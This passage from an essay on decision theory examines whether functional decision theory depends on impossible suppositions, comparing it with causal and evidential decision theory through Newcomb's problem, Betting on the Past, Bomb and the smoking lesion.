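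Some impossible suppositions seem to work differently. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P equalling NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine internet encryption failing if P equalled NP, and they think this consequence would still seem right after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. The example helps FDT's defenders because it suggests that an impossible supposition can make sense to someone who knows it is impossible. However, Soares and Fallenstein concede that formal logic gives no reason to prefer this consequence to any other.

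Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised probabilities would be coherent, an objection that MacAskill mentions too. When the agent supposes that A takes two boxes, she presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, although those axioms may entail that A takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory can use a theorem by Joyce, which shows that an agent maximises expected utility if her preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

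His remaining worry is about what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT recommends a different act in Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends an act in some unrelated problem, and she could hold that recommendation fixed or let it change too. If she lets it change, she may choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of what a different act would gain her in the other problem.

Jack Thompson's *Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that even the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 can be understood in many ways. Taken literally, it implies that 0 ≠ 0, and then that no number equals itself. Alternatively, addition might fail only for this pair of numbers. Then 1 + 6288 + 1047 would still be 7336, so the result of a sum would depend on how its terms were grouped. Or the numeral "1048" might refer to some other number, which would leave arithmetic unchanged. Someone who supposes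 that FDT recommends taking two boxes must similarly decide whether that recommendation is a single exception or follows from a different way of reasoning throughout.

Thompson tentatively suggests using the explosion of consequences as a test. If an agent can derive a contradiction from supposing that FDT recommends an act, she discards that supposition, leaving only the act that FDT really recommends. A logically omniscient agent would gain little from this test, because she already knows what her function outputs, and after discarding every other supposition she would have nothing to compare it with.

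### Attempts at a formal account

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein first try the graph with a node for the agent's algorithm. If the opponent in their prisoner's dilemma instead copied the agent's act 80% of the time and otherwise did the opposite, an agent with the right graph would expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting, so she would cooperate. But Soares and Fallenstein have no general method for deriving this graph from the two programs.

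Their other attempt doesn't use the graph. The agent gets a description of her environment, which includes her own program, and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if my program outputs a, then the outcome is o". She starts with the best outcome and works down, trying each act in turn, and performs the first act for which such a proof exists. To check whether a proof exists, she needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Against an identical opponent, she finds no proof that either act gets her 3, but she then finds a proof that cooperating gets her 2, so she cooperates.

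In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, and this can make the search return the wrong act. Suppose someone uses the search to find the best act for a program that always chooses Low, when High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. One can prove that the program does not choose Medium, so one can also prove that if it chose Medium, the outcome would be 3. If the search gets to Medium before High, it returns Medium.

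Soares and Fallenstein explain why this doesn't happen when the agent searches for her own best act. If it were provable that she does not perform some act a, it would also be provable that a leads to the best outcome. The search would then stop at the best outcome and return either a or another act with such a proof. If it returned a, arithmetic would have proved something false. They conclude that, if arithmetic is consistent, either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no act that she provably does not perform. In the second case, the proofs she finds describe real consequences.

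The method therefore relies on a limit to what the agent can prove about herself. Suppose a logically omniscient agent used the same rule but accepted every true sentence of this form, not just the provable ones. If she cooperates against her copy, "if I defect, I get 3" is true because she does not defect, so the rule tells her to defect. If she defects, "if I cooperate, I get 3" is likewise true, and the rule tells her to cooperate, so she cannot follow the rule whichever she does. This supports the weak form of the suggestion, since at least one way of making FDT's reasoning precise works only for an agent with limited logical knowledge.

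Kocurek answers the worry about incoherent probabilities by treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, the agent considers interpretations of the symbols on which that sentence is true. These interpretations are possible, so her probabilities for them can be coherent. A similar approach works for intuitionists, logicians who do not accept that every claim is either true or false. A theorist can describe their beliefs with ordinary probabilities, provided the theorist does not confuse the intuitionists' "not" with the standard one.

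She still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this depends on the context and the problem is solvable, but leaves the best solution open. One option Kocurek raises is to let artificial agents learn which assumptions about dependence yield the most utility in typical situations. This might help engineers, but it would not settle the dispute with causal decision theorists, who do not accept that the act that yields the most utility against a predictor is the rational one.

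### Why a theory of logical uncertainty is not enough

A theory of logical uncertainty, such as Garrabrant's logical induction, might help solve these problems. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski said that logical induction goes a long way towards answering the objection about coherence, but that it has so far produced only a logically uncertain version of EDT's conditional probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what such a conditional leaves out with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked up the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer. An agent who is unsure what her program will output can make the same mistake about her own calculation. Given that it outputs "take the $1", it has presumably calculated that the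 $1 is worth more. To avoid this inference, she needs a rule about which connections to preserve and which to break, and her probabilities do not supply one.

A logically omniscient agent cannot start from these conditional probabilities because, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, nobody has defined probabilities conditional on false logical sentences. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are supposed to fail when a deterministic program outputs something other than its actual output, and they are not sure that the question has a meaningful answer.

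### Whether causal decision theorists also suppose the impossible

FDT's defenders reply that causal decision theorists are in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares made this point by comparing an act that conflicts with the agent's decision function to a calculator showing the wrong sum. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine such an act. He says that when they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they are considering a scenario in which her decision function outputs one box. He adds that the versions of CDT due to David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms do not involve impossible propositions, and that Pearl's probably does not either.

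Schwarz's answer holds up for an agent who knows all of logic and her own program. Suppose she runs program B on working hardware, and B takes two boxes. To imagine taking one box, she has to suppose that one of these facts is false. A causal decision theorist can suppose that she runs a different program or that her hardware fails, either of which could have been true. Knowing all of logic therefore does not make this supposition impossible, but it shows her what else would have to be different.

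Demski once argued that causal decision theorists cannot avoid the problem, because physics is mathematics, so a supposition about physics is ultimately one about mathematics. Another commenter answered that mathematicians describe many physical systems by a state and a rule for how the state changes. We can suppose that the state suddenly changes and apply the rule from there, which breaks the rule at one moment but requires no false mathematics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

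In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz explains that an agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, so a causal decision theorist would like to hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do. If she holds both fixed and supposes that she does something else, she supposes a contradiction. She has to let either the past or the laws vary, though she controls neither.

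### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses this fact against CDT in "Betting on the Past", a case he sets out in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. An agent who is certain that the world is deterministic has to accept one of two bets, Bet 1 by raising her hand or Bet 2 by lowering it. Both concern a proposition P, which is roughly that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

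| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

A causal decision theorist reasons that the distant past is beyond her control, and that Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. So she takes Bet 1 by raising her hand. But if she raises her hand, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. P is true for anyone who takes Bet 2, so they always win $1. Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. Knowing more logic does not help her. If she works out beforehand that she will take Bet 1, she knows she is about to lose $1, but she still thinks Bet 2 would have cost her $10.

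Ahmed considers the objection that two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur, so the choice is between losing $1 and winning $1. He answers that a causal decision theorist cannot simplify the table this way, because her own rule gives those two outcomes some weight. Another objection is that the case is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Ahmed replies that many people take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but everyone he has asked prefers Bet 2. He also thinks the case is harder to dismiss as science fiction than Newcomb's problem, since plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

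Rejecting determinism does not solve the problem either. Ahmed describes a version where the laws of nature make the agent only 80% likely to be on the losing side of the first bet. That bet wins $3 or loses $1, so it is worth 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20. The other bet wins $1 with probability 80% and loses $3 otherwise, so it is worth $0.20. The first bet still pays $2 more than the other in either state of the world, so a causal decision theorist takes it.

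In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz argues that Ahmed's presentation makes Bet 2 look better than it is. If the person offering the bets decides who has won by watching the agent's hand, the payoff depends on her act rather than on the past, and a causal decision theorist will lower her hand. To avoid this, Schwarz would ideally spell out P as a list of possible ancient states of the world. He thinks that version resembles Newcomb's problem, and to the extent that he has an intuition about it, he would raise his hand.

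Schwarz finds a related case of Ahmed's more troubling. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of physics. She can raise her hand to affirm the theory or lower it to deny it, and she wants only to say something true. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if she had acted differently, the distant past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the laws. Suppose the theory is true and she affirms it. If she had denied it, a law would have been broken, so the theory would have been false and her denial true. Now suppose the theory is true and she denies it. If she had affirmed it, the theory would again have been false, so her affirmation would have been no better than her denial. If the theory is false, denying it is better. Denial is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so she should deny a theory that she is confident is true. He agrees with Ahmed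 that this is the wrong answer.

Causal decision theorists have proposed several repairs. Cian Dorr holds that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, which gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases. Schwarz objects that this abandons part of the motivation for CDT, since the agent does not bring about a better past by lowering her hand. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, tie the relevant counterfactuals to facts about the actual world, which lets a causal decision theorist bet sensibly on the laws. Schwarz is tempted to say that CDT gives no answer in either case, because the suppositions may be undefined.

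Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that the conflict is more general. Causal decision theorists would like to say both that someone who is confident of a deterministic theory and cares only about speaking the truth must affirm it, and that an agent must take two boxes in problems like Newcomb's. Elga argues that no theory on which agents evaluate an act by supposing that they perform it allows both claims. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, challenges an assumption of his proof. Fusco treats laws of nature as predictors and relies on the fact that CDT's advice can depend on how likely the agent thinks each of her acts is, as it does in Damascus.

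In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) gives an account on which, if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. A causal decision theorist would like to hold both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. In a deterministic world, no possible scenario combines them with a different choice, so the account cannot rest on a single scenario in which all three hold. Schwarz similarly worries that some other versions of CDT that give the intuitive answers use outcomes that seem either incomplete or contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares's charge is therefore more plausible against these repaired versions of CDT than against the standard ones.

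A functional decision theorist can hold both the past and the laws fixed, because she lets a mathematical truth vary, namely what her function outputs. She might say that if her function had output "lower", the same past and laws would have determined that she lowered her hand. P would then have been true, so she should take Bet 2. But if P is Schwarz's list of ancient states, it includes only states that actually lead to her lowering her hand. Supposing a different output changes neither the list nor the past, so P does not change either, and Bet 1 is $9 better. In this case, whether she disagrees with a causal decision theorist depends on what else she takes to be true under the impossible supposition.

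## What an agent supposes when it weighs an option

When an agent supposes that she chooses differently, she has to decide what else would be different. CDT and FDT are two ways of deciding this, and there are at least three others. Most of them do not require her to suppose anything impossible.

### Five suppositions on one graph

A predictor scans an agent's brain on Friday, works out what the program in it will do, and fills box B or leaves it empty. On Monday the agent chooses. Her brain runs program A, which takes one box, and she wants to know what would happen if she took both. The graph has these arrows:

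- upbringing → Friday's brain state → Monday's disposition → act
- Friday's brain state → prediction
- Friday's brain state → a headache on Sunday
- output of program A → act, prediction, and the act of a distant machine

Her disposition on Monday is the physical state that determines which program she runs when she chooses. The headache is a side effect of the state that the predictor scanned. The distant machine also runs program A, but its builders have never had contact with her. The arrows in the bottom row represent logical connections, and a causal decision theorist would leave them out.

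The agent can suppose that she takes both boxes in five ways:

- She can intervene on the act, as CDT requires. Her brain still runs program A, but her hand takes both boxes, perhaps because of a fault.
- She can intervene on Monday's disposition. She now runs program B, which takes both boxes, but the predictor scanned her before the change.
- She can intervene on Friday's brain state, which is a common cause of her act and the prediction. She has been running B since Friday, so the predictor found B in the scan.
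- She can intervene on the output of her decision function, as FDT requires. Her brain is just as it was, but program A now takes both boxes wherever anyone runs it.
- She can condition on the act, as EDT requires. She treats two-boxing as news and revises her beliefs about everything that correlates with it.

The table shows what else would differ under each supposition. The bottom row applies only if she is unsure which program she runs, since otherwise two-boxing would have probability zero.

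| Supposition | Prediction | Headache | Upbringing | Distant machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the act | same | same | same | same |
| Intervene on Monday's disposition | same | same | same | same |
| Intervene on Friday's brain state | different | different | same | same |
| Intervene on the output of A | different | same | same | different |
| Condition on the act | different | different | different | same, if she knows what A does |

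Only the bottom right cell depends on how much logic the agent knows. If she knew that she and the machine both ran A, but had not worked out what A does, she would learn what the machine does from her own act. A logically omniscient agent already knows what A does, and therefore what the machine does, before she acts.

With a 99% accurate predictor, taking two boxes comes out $1,000 ahead if the agent holds the prediction fixed when it supposes each option, and taking one box comes out $979,000 ahead if the agent lets the prediction vary with the option.

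Only the intervention on the output can require a logical impossibility. A brain can misfire on Monday, and it could have been in another state on Friday. (An agent who also holds fixed the entire past and deterministic laws faces the problem that Ahmed exploits.) But if program A takes one box, no possible world contains a working copy of A that takes two. On Kocurek's reading, an agent can suppose "my decision function takes two boxes", but only because she may imagine having a different function, which is close to imagining a different brain state.

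A logically omniscient agent can therefore find a reason to take one box without supposing anything impossible, if she intervenes on Friday's brain state. A causal decision theorist will object that the agent cannot change Friday's brain state on Monday. Both may know every logical truth and still disagree about which variable the agent should treat as open.

### Why FDT does not suppose a different kind of agent

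Schwarz asks why FDT needs the impossible supposition. An agent considering taking both boxes could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem". This is contingent, because some possible agents do take two boxes. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz does not see why that should matter. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without explaining why, that an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT and holds this fixed in every scenario she imagines.

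Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to an answer in their argument against imagining a different decision function. They argue that the prediction would stay the same, because the predictor modelled the agent's actual function.

The argument works if the agent imagines a change in her disposition on Monday, but it is much weaker if she imagines a change in her brain state on Friday, because the predictor learned about her function by scanning her. If she had been running a different function on Friday, the scan would have shown it, and the prediction would have followed from the scan by ordinary causation. Yudkowsky and Soares need the impossible supposition only where the agent's make-up has no physical influence on the other system, as with the distant machine.

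Schwarz illustrates the difference with a case called Procreation. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. If he supposed only that his own disposition were different, his father's choice would stay the same, and he would remain childless. Schwarz uses the case to argue that FDT agents can have much worse lives than CDT agents. The son's reasoning does not depend on his being unsure what FDT recommends, so he would still treat his father's choice as linked to his own if he were logically omniscient.

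Supposing an output also differs from supposing an act because the agent may never get to perform the act. In a blackmail case that Schwarz discusses, a blackmailer threatens only people she predicts will pay. If FDT recommends refusing, the blackmailer probably never threatens an FDT agent, so the agent evaluates refusal mainly by considering scenarios in which there is no threat to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT's defenders should stop describing these as scenarios in which the agent performs the act.

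### Dispositions, binding and early decisions

Before FDT existed, philosophers were already arguing about what ideally rational agents should suppose when they weigh an option. In 1986 David Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes his slogan for this, "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". Gauthier's main example is the constrained maximiser, who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with people she expects to cooperate, although she would gain by defecting.

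This works only if other people can detect her disposition. Suppose the payoffs are those of Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Suppose also that her partner reads her disposition correctly with probability q and cooperates only if he thinks she will.

Disposed to cooperate: q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q

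Disposed to defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Gauthier's agent compares dispositions that she could have had early enough for her partner to notice. The cooperative disposition is better if q, which measures how well people read one another, is greater than ¾. Whether it is that high is an empirical matter. Once her partner has made up his mind, she still gets 1 more by defecting.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher tries to fix important problems in Gauthier's version. Fisher defines a disposition as any propensity to behave in a particular way in particular circumstances, and the theory evaluates dispositions from a critical point that may come well before the choice. If a predictor examined the universe before the agent was born, the critical point must come before that examination, and the relevant disposition belongs to the physical system that later produced her. Fisher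 thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT, and argues instead that the theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Christopher Meacham reached a similar theory by considering binding. Schwarz explains in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent binds herself if she turns her future self into an automaton that will carry out her plan without deciding again. Causal decision theorists agree that someone who learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded from other puzzles that ideally rational agents need this ability. Meacham compared their conclusion to the claim that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, which he thought clearly false. In the "cohesive"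 theory that he considered in 2010, the agent doesn't need to be able to bind herself, because she acts on the complete plan that had the highest expected utility by her initial beliefs, whether or not she bound herself to it. When she weighs an alternative, she supposes that she follows a different plan throughout.

Wolfgang Spohn, who had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, goes furthest in using CDT's own tools. His *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if by midnight she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. If she puts off her decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and she can foresee this the night before. But if she decides before midnight,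 her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. She should then decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth more to her than a few hours of good health.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. His graphs contain a separate node for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If the decision causes both the act and the prediction, an agent who compares decisions by their effects will decide to take one box. Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph in 1982, which differs only in that the arrow to the prediction starts from an earlier factor that also influences the decision. In Eells's graph, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about that factor from her act, so she takes both boxes.

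To turn his graph into the usual kind, which has no decision node, Spohn removes that node, cuts every arrow leading into the act, and adds an arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. He calls this a shadow arrow, and it means that the act and the prediction had a common cause, not that the act affected the past. Intervening on the act in the simplified graph then gives the same answer as comparing decisions in the full one.

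In Spohn's full model, the agent is certain which decision situation she is in and has beliefs about her own acts. The simplified graph contains everything she needs to choose, but it has no probabilities for the acts she is deciding about. She can therefore know a great deal about herself and still compare her options. The argument does not rely on her being ignorant of logic.

Its weak point, as Spohn admits, is timing. In the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has acted. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent can still change her mind in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that if she expects to decide again, she has not decided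 yet. That is plausible for someone who has accepted the toxin offer, but less so for someone who has never heard of Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz groups the theories of Fisher and Meacham with FDT, since each selects acts based on how agents who do well are disposed to act. To show that one-boxers need not do better overall, he describes Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she thinks the agent would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here. If the demon makes no mistakes, people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would take two get $1,001,000. If an agent is equally likely to face either problem and both predictors are infallible, she can expect $500,500 if she is a one-boxer and $501,000 if she is a two-boxer.

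Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks it is as fair as Newcomb's problem, since a demon rewards people for a disposition in both. A commenter on his post answered that people reward trustworthiness all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. That may well be true, but then the case for a one-boxing disposition depends on which problems are common.

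*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a different objection, that a reward for having an irrational disposition does not make the resulting acts any more reasonable. A two-boxer may wish that she had been a one-boxer on Friday and still see no reason to leave $1,000 behind on Monday.

### Sorting theories by where they intervene

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* puts these options into one scheme. Each ordinary variable in its graphs is paired with a second variable that represents the mechanism behind it. For the act, that mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do after each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism behind the prediction depends on this rule. The scheme classifies theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, whether she does so on the act or the rule, and whether the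 arrows in her graph are physical or logical. In "updateless" theories, she conditions or intervenes on the rule and does not condition on what she has observed.

| Theory | What the agent does | Arrows | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on the act and the observation | either kind | one box |
| CDT | intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | physical | two boxes |
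| Updateful FDT | intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | logical | one box |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on the rule | either kind | one box |
| Updateless CDT | intervenes on the rule | physical | one box |
| FDT | intervenes on the rule | logical | one box |

The row for updateless CDT is the important one for an agent who knows all of logic. The theory uses only physical causation and never requires her to suppose anything impossible, yet it gives the same answer as FDT in Newcomb's problem. The two theories differ when she plays against a twin, because a physical intervention on her rule changes what her source code compiles to only on her own machine, while a logical intervention changes what it compiles to everywhere.

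The suppositions also differ in what evidence could support them. Experimenters could test what follows from an act by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, they could randomly assign decision rules. Nobody has described an experiment that assigns outputs to a mathematical function, and more logical knowledge would not provide such an experiment.

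Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a similar theory, policy-based CDT. Barnett thinks CDT is right that causal dependence matters but gives the wrong advice when there are predictors or simulations, so the agent should intervene on a policy. Barnett explicitly assumes an agent with unlimited computing power, so this departure from two-boxing does not depend on the agent's reasoning being limited. Barnett also asks what a policy is and when it exists. In the scanning example, a policy affects the prediction if it is already in place on Friday but not if the agent adopts it on Monday.

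A pragmatic version of FDT, which appeared in July 2026, is meant to keep the logical link without a theory of impossible suppositions. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of following it. She then looks for processes elsewhere in the world that match her own decision process once she relabels their inputs and outputs. MacAskill's foreign calculator, which shows minus signs where ours shows none, matches an ordinary calculator in this sense. For each match, she works out which way of responding to inputs would be best if the other process responded the same way, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If no match improves on CDT's recommendation, she follows CDT.

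Suppose an agent gives probability q to the predictor having simulated her, and otherwise regards the contents of box B as unrelated to her choice. If the predictor did simulate her, one-boxing gains $979,000. If not, it costs $1,000. One-boxing is better if q × $979,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000, or when q is above roughly one in a thousand.

Pragmatic FDT gives an agent a practical way to decide where the logical arrows go. But she must still imagine that a simulation that has already run gave a different answer, and if she knows all of logic, she knows that the program could not have given one. Logical omniscience would help her recognise matching programs, but it could not guarantee that she finds them all. If she assumes that she can, she may contradict herself, because someone could set up a match that exists if and only if she fails to find it.

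### Acts and decision procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill explains the dispute differently, by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. A utilitarian, likewise, may do more good by keeping promises than by calculating the consequences of each one. MacAskill takes CDT to be a criterion for judging acts. He thinks FDT's defenders are mostly asking which decision procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to it.

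If so, both camps can be right, and MacAskill offers a theory that combines their answers. According to global CDT, the right act, the right character and the right decision procedure are each the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one. This could be true if the agent will play repeatedly, or if others can tell what sort of person she is. The best procedure depends on the world. MacAskill says he would want his child to follow EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and to follow anything except FDT in a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake.

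Greene similarly locates the disagreement in the choice of what to vary in an experiment. If experimenters vary the act in Newcomb's problem and hold fixed everything the act does not cause, two-boxers end up $1,000 richer. If they vary the decision theory that people follow, those whose theory recommends one box end up far richer, because the theory affects the prediction. Both experiments measure causal effects. The disagreement remains even though Greene stipulates that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited processing power.

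This explains a good deal, but the two camps remain incompatible. Under global CDT, an agent in front of the boxes should take both, even if she was right to become a one-boxer, whereas under FDT she should take only one. FDT also credits her with what the distant machine does, but global CDT does not, because it evaluates procedures only by what they cause.

MacAskill's sharpest example is called Bomb. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She can see the bomb and a note from the predictor that it had predicted "right". According to MacAskill, FDT requires her to take the left box and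 die, because if her algorithm chose "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. He thinks this violates the basic principle that someone who is certain of her situation and of every payoff should take the option with the highest payoff.

In his reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski defends the verdict using UDT, which evaluates policies by the beliefs the agent had before she observed anything. If the simulation also sees a bomb, an agent whose policy is to go left regardless almost never meets a real one, and saves $100. By her prior beliefs, this is the better policy as long as she values her life at less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. If the simulation sees an empty box, she can infer from the real bomb that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT also recommends going right. Demski adds that a decision problem should always come with a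 well-specified way of getting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He would judge agents by how well they do across everything that the construction can produce.

MacAskill objects that prior beliefs are a poor standard. Someone might expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then taste both and find that she prefers hummus. By her prior beliefs, he says, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that UDT compares policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by her prior beliefs than "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich objection but not the bomb objection. In the bomb case, MacAskill judges the choice by what the agent now knows, while Demski judges it by what the agent expected beforehand, and they would still disagree if the agent knew every logical truth.

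## The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a medical condition connects the agent's choice with the outcome, rather than a predictor as in Newcomb's problem and Bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from Brian Skyrms and give it the same dollar amounts as Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion and can do nothing about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

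Philosophers discussed a similar example soon after Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In *Letter to David Lewis*, dated May 1972, Stalnaker (1980) imagines a man deciding whether to smoke, with two equally likely explanations for the link between smoking and cancer. One is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The other is that smoking causes cancer. Stalnaker wants him to ask how likely he would be to get cancer if he smoked, not how likely cancer is given that he smokes, so only the second explanation counts against smoking. Stalnaker adds that only an ostrich would do something merely because it would be evidence of a good outcome.

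### Newcomb's problem under other names

The smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, an insight that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). To get from one to the other, we only have to rename the variables:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| disposed to take two boxes | has the lesion |
| disposed to take one box | does not have the lesion |
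| prediction of two boxes | cancer |
| prediction of one box | no cancer |
| box B empty | dead |
| box B full | alive |
| take both boxes | smoke |
| take only box B | refrain |

An evidential decision theorist can therefore reuse her figures from Newcomb's problem. She expects $990,000 if she refrains and $11,000 if she smokes, so she refrains. A causal decision theorist reasons that smoking does not change her chance of cancer, whatever it is, and leaves her $1,000 better off, so she smokes.

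According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and also smoke. Causal decision theorists use this parallel to defend two-boxing. They say that refraining from smoking is clearly foolish because it cannot remove the lesion, and that leaving $1,000 behind is likewise foolish because it cannot fill the other box.

FDT agents take one box and smoke, so FDT's defenders need a relevant difference between the problems. Yudkowsky and Soares find one by offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. One binds her to take only box B and takes effect before the prediction, so she accepts it. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She declines it because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. They cite Burgess, a causal decision theorist, for these reactions.

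The test relies only on ordinary causation, since an early commitment influences the prediction but not the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion. They say that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function, while the cancer does not. (MacAskill challenges this distinction with a series of cases that leads gradually from a lesion to a predictor.)

### A model with two decision functions

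An FDT agent cannot reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem, since the arrow from her decision function to the prediction has no counterpart here. To build the new graph, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify how the lesion makes people smoke. In their model, the lesion changes people's preferences. An agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and one without it values smoking at −$1.

FDT takes an agent's goals as an input, so the two kinds of agent run different decision functions. We can write F₁ for the output of the function that agents with the lesion run, and F₂ for the output of the other. The lesion determines which of them controls the act:

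- with the lesion, the act is F₁
- without the lesion, the act is F₂

The agent does not know which function she runs. She uses her preferences when she calculates, but she cannot access them as facts about herself.

Suppose she has the lesion, though she gives this only a probability of p. Let q be her probability that F₂ is "smoke". She intervenes on F₁. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 1% if she has the lesion, which is worth $10,000, and 99% if she does not, which is worth $990,000.

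F₁ = smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

F₁ = refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The terms for not having the lesion are the same in both lines, because F₁ does not control her act in that case. She smokes because smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, where p is the chance that F₁ controls her act and $1,000 is the value of smoking. An agent without the lesion intervenes on F₂ instead and finds that smoking would cost her (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains.

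### The same agent with all the logic

The unknown q is a case of logical uncertainty. A logically omniscient agent can compute both functions and find that F₁ is "smoke" and F₂ is "refrain", so for her q is 0. She still does not know which function she runs, since that depends on whether she has a lesion.

Her act would now be perfect evidence about the lesion. If she learned that she had smoked, she would be certain that she had it, and if she learned that she had refrained, she would be certain that she did not. Before she acts, she gives smoking the same probability as the lesion, p. If p is ½, the three theories yield these figures:

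| | Smoke | Refrain | Advantage of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | $500,500 | $500,000 | $500 |
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | −$979,000 |

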